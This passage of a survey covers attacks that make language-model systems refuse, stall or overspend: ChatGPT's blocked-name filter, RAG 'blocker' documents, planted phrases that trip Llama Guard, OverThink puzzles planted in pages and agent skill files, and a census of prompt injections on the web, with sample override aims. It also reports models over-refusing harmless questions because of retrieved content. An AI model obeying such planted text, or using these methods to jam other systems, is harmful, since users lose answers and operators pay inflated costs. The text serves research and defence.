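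This was one informal attempt, and the page was almost certain to cause trouble, because it is hard to summarise an article about blocked names without using them. The second prediction concerns a page on another subject, where the name is irrelevant to the user's question. ChatGPT could summarise such a page without writing the name, and then a filter on replies would not be triggered. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. If the filter also checked the pages that ChatGPT fetched, the name's presence on the page would have been enough to trigger it, but the known tests do not show whether the filter checked those pages.

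The thread's title is also exaggerated. Another user pointed out that companies collect training pages separately from the pages a chatbot looks up to answer a question. A filter in the ChatGPT app could not stop a crawler from copying a website.

### Why these people?

Benj Edwards wrote in Ars Technica that Hood's case was "possibly" the start of the filter, and that the other names were "likely" on the list because of complaints about false statements. The article's headline is more certain, and claims to know why the names stopped ChatGPT. Techdirt objected that this was the same speculation everyone else had. Edwards replied in the comments that the purpose of the filter was known, and that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed them. OpenAI's silence is weak support, because the company was refusing to discuss individual names with anybody.

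ChatGPT's false statements about Hood and Turley are a good explanation for why their names were blocked. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a story about him and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), he writes that OpenAI never contacted him and that false stories appear to be what the blocked people have in common. But there is no known false story about Zittrain or Faber. Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT accused him of embezzlement, was not on the list. When Ars Technica tested his name, ChatGPT responded normally.

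Scorza's case looks more like a data protection matter. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and Scorza had explained on X how to use it against ChatGPT. Techdirt suspects that OpenAI blocked his name in response to his request, and that Faber might have made a similar one. Mashable (2024) adds that Scorza had helped to impose Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI another reason to take him seriously. Hanff's account fits this theory, as does OpenAI's explanation, which mentioned privacy but not defamation. Zittrain's case fits less well. He has lectured on the "right to be forgotten", but says he never asked OpenAI to exclude him.

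404 Media also checked whether the errors were linked to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. The names of other writers in the lawsuit caused no errors.

OpenAI could have used one filter for both kinds of complaint, which seems the most likely explanation for the names with a known history. Why Zittrain's and Faber's names stopped ChatGPT remains unknown. OpenAI's tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, so it may have flagged theirs by mistake too.

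### Other people with the same name

A filter that matches a name doesn't identify which person is meant. In an example from Ars Technica, ChatGPT would fail to help a teacher sort a class list that included a student called David Mayer, even though the teacher hadn't asked for information about anyone. A David Mayer who wanted help with a CV or a letter could have had the same problem. Binns told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to distinguish between people who share a name.

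The Manchester historian had already had worse problems because of his name. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias, and the historian's family told The New York Times that the coincidence had disrupted his travel, frozen financial transactions and blocked academic correspondence. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the filter. His daughter thought he would almost have enjoyed the ChatGPT affair because it vindicated his efforts to deal with the problem.

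Binns and Edwards argue that name filters block too much and also too little, because people can refer to someone without using the full name, and the information stays in the model. The cartoonist Ted Rall complained of both problems in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* in 2025. ChatGPT returned an error for Rall's name, and when Rall asked who had won a certain prize or written a certain book, it either refused to answer or named the wrong person. This could harm someone who depends on being found. Turley asks whether people should have a right to be forgotten and also a right to be known, and notes that American law has no established precedent for the latter.

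### How long the blocks lasted

Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from about May 2023 until at least December 2024. Turley wrote in mid-December 2024 that the block on his name had lasted more than a year. The block was still in place in April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT who Turley was and got only the error message.

The group saw this as political censorship because ChatGPT readily answered questions about one of Turley's opponents. A single comparison is poor evidence, and the other names on the list have no obvious politics in common. Rall, whose name was not among the original six, suspected he was being punished for a 2023 Wall Street Journal article that accused ChatGPT of libel. Turley did not believe that OpenAI was retaliating against him.

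By the spring of 2025 the filter may have been less consistent. A reader of Rall's article got the usual error for "Ted Rall", but then typed their own name and got the error followed by a description of Rall. There seems to be no public record of whether or when OpenAI removed all the remaining blocks.

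## 2024 and 2025: documents and phrases that make a model refuse

The filter that stopped ChatGPT reacted to names OpenAI had put on a list. In 2024 two research groups measured how often outsiders could make a system refuse without such a list. One group planted documents that led a model to decline questions it could have answered. The other added a few words to harmless requests so that a safety classifier rejected them.

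### How one document can block an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems look up documents and give them to a language model to answer from. A company might use one to let staff ask questions about thousands of contracts. A program called an embedding model turns each document into a vector in advance, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When someone asks a question, the program turns it into a vector too, and the system retrieves the few documents whose vectors are closest. The language model receives these documents with the question, often with instructions to use nothing else and to say it doesn't know if they don't contain the answer.

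Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, planted documents they called blockers in systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. Each blocker had one part designed to resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it. A second part was designed to make the model decline to answer, even though the model also received several ordinary documents that might contain the answer.

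The attacker in this study can add and edit a document but can't change anyone else's, and doesn't know which models the system uses. They can ask the system questions and read its replies. Many people who post reviews, edit wikis or send in customer feedback are in roughly this position, and some have a motive, such as a restaurant owner who might want an assistant to say nothing about bad reviews. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer because models often decline and there is no claim to check.

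Shafran and colleagues compared three ways to produce the part of the document that makes the model decline to answer. The first was a plain instruction, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection. The second was a short passage, written by GPT-4 Turbo, suggesting that the answer is unknown or unsafe to give. The third was an automated search for text that makes the model decline. The search produces gibberish that contains no instruction, so this method doesn't depend on the model following planted instructions.

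### How often the blockers worked

The tests used two collections, one of 2.6 million Wikipedia texts and one of 8.8 million texts from the web, with 100 questions for each. The system retrieved five documents per question, normally including the blocker. Shafran and colleagues counted a question as blocked if the system answered it before they planted the blocker but not afterwards. A wrong answer still counted as an answer. They excluded questions that the system had declined from the start. In one setting that was 51 of the 100, so some of the percentages are based on only about 50 questions. GPT-4 Turbo classified each reply as an answer or not, and its labels matched a human's in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

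These are the results for the Wikipedia collection with one of the two embedding models, when the aim was to make the model say it lacked information:

| Model | Automated search | Plain instruction | Passage by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 87% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 87% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 73% | 53% |
| Vicuna 7B | 45% | 77% | 28% |
| Vicuna 13B | 50% | 86% | 20% |
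| Mistral 7B | 34% | 82% | 29% |

All six are small open models. Across all settings, the automated search blocked between 28% and 73% of questions. Plain instructions did better in this table, but they were less reliable when the attacker wanted the model to refuse on safety grounds. In that case, the instruction's success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 82% to 21%, while the search reached 45%.

Shafran and colleagues tested whether a blocker works just by pushing a useful document out of the top five. Retrieving four ordinary documents and no blocker stopped at most 10% of the answers, and a blocker with random words in place of the jamming text stopped at most 15%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the jamming text itself. The system retrieved each blocker for its own question more than 97% of the time, and never for any of the other test questions.

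A blocker made for one model rarely worked on another. Success rates ranged from 0% to 19% between the small models and never exceeded 13% on larger ones, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Blockers made directly against commercial models stopped three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o, but ten questions are too few to conclude much. The attacker therefore needs access to the target system. The search took roughly 5,000 trial questions per document on average, which a service that watches for unusual use should notice.

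Shafran and colleagues argue that models with better safety scores are easier to block because the attack exploits their tendency to avoid harmful answers. The evidence is thin. Llama 2 7B scored highest for trustworthiness among three small models on one benchmark and was the easiest to block, but rankings from other benchmarks showed no such pattern. This tendency can still keep users from getting an answer, even without an attack. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered a filter for sexual content.

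### Defences against blocker documents

The gibberish from the automated search is easy to detect. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A value of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at each step. Ordinary documents had an average perplexity of 16 and the blockers averaged 291, so a filter could separate them almost completely. But an attacker could search for more natural text, and the plain instructions and GPT-4 Turbo's passages already have normal perplexity.

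Shafran and colleagues also tested defences that leave the document in place:

| Defence | Questions still blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the user's question | 2% to 16% | 5% to 14% of questions lost their answer with no attack, though 6% to 10% gained one |
| Reword every document | Under 10% | Expensive, and likely to damage the documents |
| Retrieve ten documents, not five | 51% on Llama 2 7B (from 66%), 26% on Vicuna 7B (from 39%) | Longer prompts, which may not fit |
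| SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions in documents | 5% to 20% | The model may ignore legitimate instructions too |

Rewording can also lead a model to answer the wrong question. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo reworded a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama 2 answered as if it were about Passover.

StruQ, another training method that teaches a model to keep instructions apart from data, greatly reduced the success of plain instructions on two of the three models tested. But the automated search's success rate rose in eight of nine comparisons, in one case from 25% to 65%. Each comparison used only 20 questions, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The direction makes sense, however, because a defence against planted instructions can't help when the text doesn't contain any.

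Shafran and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the attack. Each blocker covers one question, and the attacker must know the question's wording. The database may also change after the attacker makes the document and before someone asks the question. Planting three blockers for the same question lowered the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 66% to 46%, apparently because their effects interfered with each other.

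### A few words in a prompt template

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in October 2024) describes an attack on the safeguard classifier instead of on the model's reading of its documents. Many chat programs use prompt templates, stored text that the program combines with whatever the user types. An attacker might add text to a template through a bug in the program, or publish a template that already contains it for people to copy. When the user then asks something harmless, the classifier checks the question and the added text together and rejects both.

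The tests covered three versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and three chat models that can refuse by themselves: Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The harmless requests included general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and logic puzzles. An attacker who has a copy of the safeguard can search for an addition much more efficiently. Anyone can download Llama Guard and Vicuna, but for the two OpenAI models the attacker has to rely on trial and error.

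The table shows the share of harmless requests blocked, with the average length of the added text in brackets. The added text always came at the end of the request.

| Safeguard | With a copy to study | With a copy, English words only, toxic words banned | By trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% (42 characters) | 81.3% (55) | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% (35) | 97.8% (55) | – |
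| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% (40) | 97.6% (49) | 85.1% (12) |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 99.9% (28) | 98.1% (35) | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 52.7% (14) |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 15.5% (16) |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were at least as easy to fool as older ones, and easier by some measures. When the addition was placed at a random point in the request, the original version blocked 53.5% of requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 83.5%. Random placement matters because an attacker who plants text in a file or web page can't choose where it will appear in the model's context. But these tests put the additions into users' requests, so they don't show how a classifier would treat the same words in a long web page. Short requests were easier to get blocked than long ones, which suggests that a lot of surrounding text may weaken the effect.

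The additions were meaningless strings of words and fragments, and some contained violent or sexual terms unless the search excluded toxic words, so Zhang, Xiong and Mao are a little generous in calling them seemingly safe. Anyone who opened the template would probably find them strange, and the researchers acknowledge that inspecting the template can remove the threat. But few people check the templates they use. The results with toxic words banned also show that blocking templates with offensive words would not be enough.

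GPT-4o resisted much better than the rest. Additions made for Llama Guard 3 got only 0.7% of requests blocked on GPT-4o, compared with 65.8% on Llama Guard 2. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that better reasoning makes a model less sensitive to nonsense. They did not test this, and other differences between the models could also explain the results.

Another version of the attack corrupts the safeguard's training. Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. An attacker who can slip examples into this training can teach the model to refuse harmless requests. Ten such examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests. In a variant with 20 examples, the model learned to refuse when a particular sentence appeared, and that sentence then blocked 77.8% of requests. GPT-4o was again more resistant, with rates of 2.3% and 12.5% respectively. The attacker needs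 much more access for this than for changing a template, but the sentence can be ordinary and polite, so inspecting the template would not reveal the attack.

Two existing defences did more harm than good when Zhang, Xiong and Mao applied them to the attacks on Llama Guard and Vicuna. One makes random changes to the text before the safeguard judges it, and the other adds protective text. They lowered the attack's success rate, in some cases to around 40%, but the safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones when nobody was attacking.

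### Why a low false positive rate offers little protection

The usual measure of how often a safeguard blocks the wrong thing is its false positive rate:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

FP (false positives) is the number of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, and TN (true negatives) is the number of harmless requests it lets through. The rate is therefore the share of all harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

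Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests a day and its classifier blocks 100 of them. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, which sounds very good. Now suppose that one customer, who sends 200 of those requests, has installed a template with a planted phrase that works 97% of the time:

| | Harmless requests | Blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with the altered template | 200 | 194 | 97% |
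| Everyone else | 99,800 | about 100 | 0.1% |
| Whole service | 100,000 | about 294 | 0.29% |

The customer has lost almost the entire service, but the operator's overall rate of blocked requests is still below a third of one percent. The problem would be obvious if the operator counted blocked requests separately for each customer.

The original 0.1% was accurate, but it was an average over normal requests. People rarely type meaningless strings that a classifier flags as dangerous, so these strings barely affect the average, but an attacker can choose one and use it every time. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on a million ordinary requests might block nearly all of them if someone added the right 30 characters.

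A planted phrase stays in the template, so it blocks the retry as well as the first request. If blocks were instead independent accidents at a rate of 0.1%, two in a row would happen about once in a million requests. To find out how a safeguard performs under attack, testers have to search for additions that trigger it, then measure how often it blocks requests containing them.

### Later tests, from 2025 and 2026

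The two studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. Later researchers repeated the document attacks on somewhat newer models and found ways to weaken them and to make them harder to notice.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried all three kinds of blocker on GPT-4o mini. Their attacker could plant several texts per question, not just one, which may be why the rates were so high. They then added correct texts to the database for each question and ran the attacks again. The results for a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia were:

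| Type of blocker | Original database | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| Passage by another model | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| Automated search | 59% | 1% | 1% |

The attacks collapsed mainly because the correct texts displaced the planted ones among the five texts the system retrieved. This is encouraging for subjects that many documents cover. But each correct text began with the user's question, which made it unusually easy to retrieve. Ordinary documents that contain the answer might not displace a planted text as reliably, and a question with only one good source would get little protection.

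The benchmark also produced different results for some defences. Rewording the question hardly helped, and neither did a perplexity filter, even against the automated search. Zhang, Xin and colleagues explain that a large database contains so many kinds of writing that it is hard to choose a cut-off for the filter. Two methods that let the model draw on its own knowledge worked much better. In one, InstructRAG, the model is told to explain how the retrieved texts support its answer, and to answer from memory if they are useless or harmful. This cut the attacks' success rates to 7% for plain instructions and 0% for the other two types. The system then answered about 80% of the questions correctly under attack, compared with 99% without an attack. Relying on the model's own knowledge should work less well for questions about a company's private documents, because the model has no memory of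 them.

Another defence, TrustRAG, filters the retrieved texts before the model answers. It brought all three success rates down to 1% or less, but it also produced false positives, often throwing out every retrieved text when all of them were harmless. In many settings, a system with TrustRAG was less accurate under attack than an ordinary system with no attack, usually by more than 20 percentage points.

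Zhang, Xin and colleagues also compared ten language models and found all of them vulnerable in the original database. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the others, especially when the attacker tried to plant a false answer.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, combined the ideas of the two 2024 studies. They planted documents containing a plainly harmful request, so that the model's safety training would make it refuse the user's harmless question. Malware authors were using a similar trick on AI tools by mid-2026. With one planted text per question, the method blocked 25.4% of the Wikipedia questions on GPT-4 and 68.6% on GPT-3.5. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the rates were 79.3% and 94.7%, but the test system had declined 43% of those questions before any attack. An attacker who knew the embedding model could also make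 one text block several similar questions.

Harmful documents can make a model refuse even when no attacker planted them. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave models harmless questions with sets of retrieved texts, most of them sets that included harmful material. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Adjusting the models' internal activity as they generated each token reduced these rates to 4.3% and 0%. The researchers chose the settings for this adjustment using some of the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Their results suggest that a system that searches the open web could refuse quite often on subjects such as medicine or chemistry because of what it finds.

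*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for such refusals. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, so a model may also come to associate refusing with the harmless parts of their wording. The study removed the openly harmful words from harmful requests. In the model's internal representations, harmless requests that it refused were closer to the remaining text than those it accepted were. This may also partly explain why a short, meaningless addition can block a request.

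A planted document can also keep a model from answering without making it refuse. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, made documents that lead a model to discuss the subject fluently without committing to an answer, for instance by inventing a disagreement between sources. Three small open models gave this kind of reply 79% to 98% of the time. Rewording the question and retrieving more documents made little difference, and a perplexity filter did no better than chance on the Wikipedia questions. Software that looks for refusals found almost no refusals in the replies. A user would probably assume that the database didn't contain the answer.

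Shafran and colleagues had left open whether natural-looking blockers could work without instructions and without another language model to write them. The new documents partly answer this, since they look natural and don't rely on an explicit order, but a language model wrote them. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that the documents also worked on commercial models, though they tested only GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only on a small scale. Much more capable models have since replaced all three.

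Planted text can cause false positives in safety classifiers, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that it can also slow them down. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) extended the false-positive attack to classifiers that handle images as well as text. Its attacks made these classifiers reject harmless material 78% to 84% of the time in tests where the attacker did not know the simulated users' questions in advance.

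## 2024 to 2026: content that keeps a model working too long

Blocker documents and planted phrases make a system give up too early, but planted content can also keep a model working long after it should have finished. The user then waits, the operator (whoever runs the service and pays for the model) gets a bigger bill, or the job hits a limit and stops. In 2023, Bing Chat often timed out when a web page gave it a slow task, but only later studies measured the cost of such content.

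### What makes a reply expensive

Providers usually charge by the token, and tokens that a model writes cost more than tokens it reads. For one run of the model:

cost = (tokens read × reading price) + (tokens written × writing price)

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Users often can't see these reasoning tokens, but providers charge for them as output. Agents cost even more because the model rereads its whole context after every tool call.

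Suppose reading costs $2 per million tokens and writing costs $10. A chatbot reads a 7,000-token page and writes 600 tokens. An agent starts from the same page and also writes 600 tokens per round, and each round adds 2,000 tokens to its context:

| Job | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 7,000 | 600 | $0.02 |
| One answer with 12 times the writing | 7,000 | 7,200 | $0.09 |
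| Agent, 10 rounds | 160,000 | 6,000 | $0.38 |
| Agent, 40 rounds | 1,840,000 | 24,000 | $3.92 |

Twelve times the writing makes the single answer only about four times as expensive, because the cost of reading the page stays the same. But four times as many rounds make the agent's job ten times as expensive, because it keeps rereading a longer and longer context. (Many providers give a discount for rereading, which would reduce this.)

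### Pictures that lengthen a reply

In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) computed small changes to pictures that made models describe the pictures at great length. The attack required a copy of the model, as did most of the pixel attacks of 2023.

The attack tries to keep the model from ending its reply, by adjusting the pixels to reduce this average:

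(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens in the reply, and p₁ to p_N are the model's probabilities for the end-of-text token at each position. Lowering these probabilities has a limited effect on its own, because a model that keeps choosing the same words tends to reach the same ending. Gao and colleagues therefore also made the model less certain of each next token and made its internal representations more varied. On BLIP-2, pursuing each of the three aims alone produced captions of 104 to 140 tokens, and pursuing all three together produced captions of 227 tokens.

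They tested four open models on 1,000 photographs from each of two collections, and moved no colour value by more than 8. These are the averages for one collection:

| Model | Caption length in tokens | Waiting time in seconds | Energy in joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 → 319 | 0.2 → 5.1 | 10 → 407 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 → 227 | 0.4 → 8.0 | 16 → 322 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 → 140 | 3.0 → 6.2 | 152 → 316 |
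| MiniGPT-4 | 45 → 321 | 10.4 → 67.1 | 330 → 2,113 |

Waiting time and energy use rose roughly in line with caption length. Averaged over the four models, captions were 7.87 times as long in this collection and 8.56 times as long in the other. But the increase ranged from about twofold for InstructBLIP to more than thirtyfold for BLIP, whose original captions were very short. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

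Even with a limit of 2, BLIP-2's captions were about ten times their normal length. At the same limit, Bailey and colleagues' images never made the model produce a fixed sentence. The two results come from different models, but long output is plausibly easier to cause than one exact reply.

The rambling was also easy to spot, since a user who wanted a one-line caption would get a page of invented objects. Of the objects that BLIP named, the share that weren't in the picture rose from 11% to 80%. Gao and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens, and an operator who needs only captions could set a much lower cap.

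### A needless problem and a correct answer

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants unrelated problems in text that a reasoning model retrieves to answer a question. The model works through these problems in reasoning the user doesn't see, then answers the question normally. A 2026 revision of the paper extends the tests to newer models and coding agents.

In one example, a user asked what year the first human landed on Mars, and the model received a Wikipedia article. Without the attack, the model used 384 reasoning tokens to conclude that nobody has landed there. It used 10,624 to reach the same conclusion when the article contained a planted calculation.

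Problems that people find hard don't necessarily take a model the longest. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models work longest when a task has many small steps that they can check and redo.

The main test covered nine models and used one general text that the attacker could add to any page. The table shows five of them, with 100 questions about long web pages and 100 about short passages:

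| Model | Reasoning tokens, long pages | Correct | Reasoning tokens, short passages | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 | 97% → 97% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% |

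The paper's most striking figure, a 46-fold increase, is o1's result on short passages. The planted problem made o1 use about 7,000 extra tokens in both tests. The multiple is larger for short passages only because those questions needed little reasoning to begin with, so the number of extra tokens is a better measure of the damage.

Accuracy on these questions hardly changed. It changed more on murder mysteries, which require several steps of reasoning about a long story. Claude 3.7's score fell from 80% to 66% and Gemini 2.5's rose from 58% to 66%, but with only about 50 mysteries, these changes may be partly due to chance.

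The planted text also worked across models, unlike most of the blocker documents and computed images. Text tuned on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold, slightly more than text tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself did. The text probably works across models because it is a readable problem that any capable model can recognise and try to solve.

Newer models used more tokens under attack. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more vulnerable. Attacks certainly lead to larger bills with the newer models, whose tokens are also more expensive, but a model that thinks for longer about everything would show the same increase in tokens.

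The researchers also planted problems in the files that coding agents read. The most effective place was a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a particular kind of job:

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Other output tokens, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 | 2,657 → 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 | 2,495 → 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 | 182 → 389 |

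All the finished programs passed their tests. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three because its reasoning increased least. But its other output quadrupled because it wrote extra files to solve the planted problem. A developer who looked through those files might discover the attack.

In follow-up work, *CODE* (2026) attacks reasoning through a system's document collection, and *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) attacks it through text that a robot sees in its surroundings.

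### Why a correct answer hides the attack

People usually judge a chatbot by its answer, and here the answer is right. Many users pay a flat fee or nothing, so they don't see the extra cost either. They may notice a delay, but reasoning models are often slow anyway. The operator sees the token count, but a high count could mean that someone asked a hard question. A refusal or a cut-off reply is easier to detect because it leaves a record that software can search for.

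Detectors for harmful content don't help much, because a maths problem isn't harmful. Kumar and colleagues tried three, including Llama Guard, and none flagged the planted text. A person reading the page might well notice that the problem doesn't belong there, and a detector built to find out-of-place material might flag it. Some live web pages contain cruder instructions for AI readers to produce endless output, which the user would notice.

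### Slow safety checks and full contexts

Many agents must wait for another model to do a safety check before they act. *From Shield to Target* found that planted text could make these checks take up to 148 times as long, and that one poisoned document could delay other agents that share the checker.

Malware authors can try to avoid detection by using up a model's context. Security companies use language models to scan code, and a scanner that runs out of context may never reach the dangerous part. ESET, a security company, reports that researchers found a software package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. The author apparently hoped to fill the scanner's context, whereas other malware tries to provoke a refusal. ESET doesn't report whether this worked on any scanner.

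Large files can hide malicious code from AI models. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that models detected it in fewer than a fifth of the largest files, and SecurityBrief puts the rate for small files at close to 100%. According to SecurityBrief, models often missed the code even when it fitted in the context window, so a larger window may not solve the problem.

### What limits do to long jobs

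An operator can limit how much a model reads, writes and does, but every limit also affects people with a genuine reason to exceed it:

| Defence | Effect on an attack | Effect on a legitimate long job |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on tokens written | Bounds the cost of each reply | May cut off a hard problem before any answer appears |
| Time limit | Ends the wait and frees the machine | May end a job that is slow only because the service is busy |
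| Cap on tool calls | Stops loops and repeated rereading | Stops research or programming that needs many files |
| Shorter extracts | Reduces reading and may leave out the planted text | May leave out the passage with the answer |
| Cost alarm | Does nothing until someone responds | Causes some false alarms |

A tight token cap limits what the operator spends but can leave the user worse off. Under the OverThink attack, the correct answer arrives late. If the model reaches its cap while still working on the planted problem, the user gets no answer, the operator still pays for the tokens used, and an attacker who wanted to stop the service has succeeded.

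*From Shield to Target* points out that when a safety checker reaches its token limit, the system must either let the action through unchecked or block it. Code scanners face the same choice, and ESET advises running further checks when a result is missing.

The right cap depends on the job. In Kumar and colleagues' main test, o1 averaged 570 reasoning tokens on questions about web pages, 1,300 on murder mysteries and more than 7,000 under attack, so a cap of 4,000 would not affect most ordinary questions. Programming jobs vary far more in size, so a fourfold increase like Claude Code's could look like the result of a slightly more ambitious request, and a cap low enough to catch it would stop many legitimate projects.

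Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning in advance, based only on the user's question, because planted text could influence an estimate that included the retrieved page. That would work for the question about Mars, but less well for a simple question about a complicated contract, because the difficulty is in the document.

Kumar and colleagues also tested cleaning up the text before the model reads it. Using GPT-4o to remove irrelevant material eliminated the extra reasoning caused by planted text tailored to its page, but roughly halved the accuracy of the answers. With the general planted text, the model still did about six times its normal reasoning and got no answers right. Rewording the retrieved text worked better. Reasoning fell to half the normal amount for the general text, with 50% accuracy, and to 1.5 times normal for the tailored text, with 40% accuracy. Accuracy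 without an attack was 60%. Kumar and colleagues call the existing defences largely ineffective, which seems too harsh a judgement of rewording. But every accuracy figure in this test is a multiple of ten, which suggests that it used very few questions.

Cost alarms that track individual jobs interfere least with legitimate work. In the earlier calculation, each affected answer costs four times as much, but if only one question in a hundred leads to the planted page, the operator's total bill rises by about 3%. An alarm on the monthly total would probably miss this, but one that compared each job with similar jobs could catch it and pause the job until the user decides whether to continue. The pause would last a minute or so if the user were at their desk, but an agent working overnight might have to wait until morning.

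## 2025 and 2026: how many web pages carry text aimed at AI models

Most of the planted text in the last three sections came from researchers' own tests, but real websites occasionally carry such text too. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 prompt injections on 11,722 pages.

The web addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made up about half of its October 2025 collection. Khodayari and colleagues added pages from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet by IP address and so find servers that other sites may not link to.

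The researchers began with phrases from known attacks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and swapped in other words until they had 3,963 phrases to search for. A match could easily be a tutorial or news story about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches in groups, opened sample pages in a browser, and checked the unresolved cases one by one. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a model. In Common Crawl, 12,075 of 27,860 matches passed. Google, which published a similar search in April 2026, also found that most of its initial matches were harmless.

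HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Khodayari and colleagues checked these less thoroughly, accepting every match because such phrases were unlikely to appear there by accident. That is plausible, but trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that about half of all the cases are in headers, so the largest group had the weakest check.

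| Source | Confirmed cases | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| All three, without duplicates | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

Only the Common Crawl row shows how common planted text is, because the Censys and Shodan data include only pages that already matched a phrase. In Common Crawl, planted text appears on about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 (a host is roughly one website). Dividing all 2,042 hosts by the number of hosts in Common Crawl would give a rate seven times too high.

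The true rate could well be higher, because Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and obeys robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers may fetch from a site. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) found that 17.8% of 6,368 leading sites used this file to block Common Crawl's crawler. Owners hostile enough to plant text for AI models have reason to block that crawler too, which keeps the planted text out of the archive.

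### A few templates on many pages

Khodayari and colleagues replaced numbers and similar details with placeholders, then merged instructions that shared most of their words. This left 363 templates, and 54 of them account for 95% of the cases.

One reason is that a single decision can produce thousands of cases. A site owner who adds a line to the server's settings may send that line with every page. People probably also copy wording from each other. The search method is another reason, since it finds only text that resembles known attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions tell the model to abandon its current task, but many of the search phrases describe exactly that.

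Disruption was the most common aim, in 57.8% of cases, and nearly all of it consisted of attempts to make the model produce garbage. One page asks for the word "cabbage" five million times. Only 13 cases tried to steal data. These are the most common templates that would spoil or end a model's reply:

| What the text asks for | Cases | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
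| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 1,025 | 5 |
| Repeat a fixed phrase without end | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |
| Send the user to another site, then stop | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Give a fixed message and reject further instructions | 458 | 458 | 1 |

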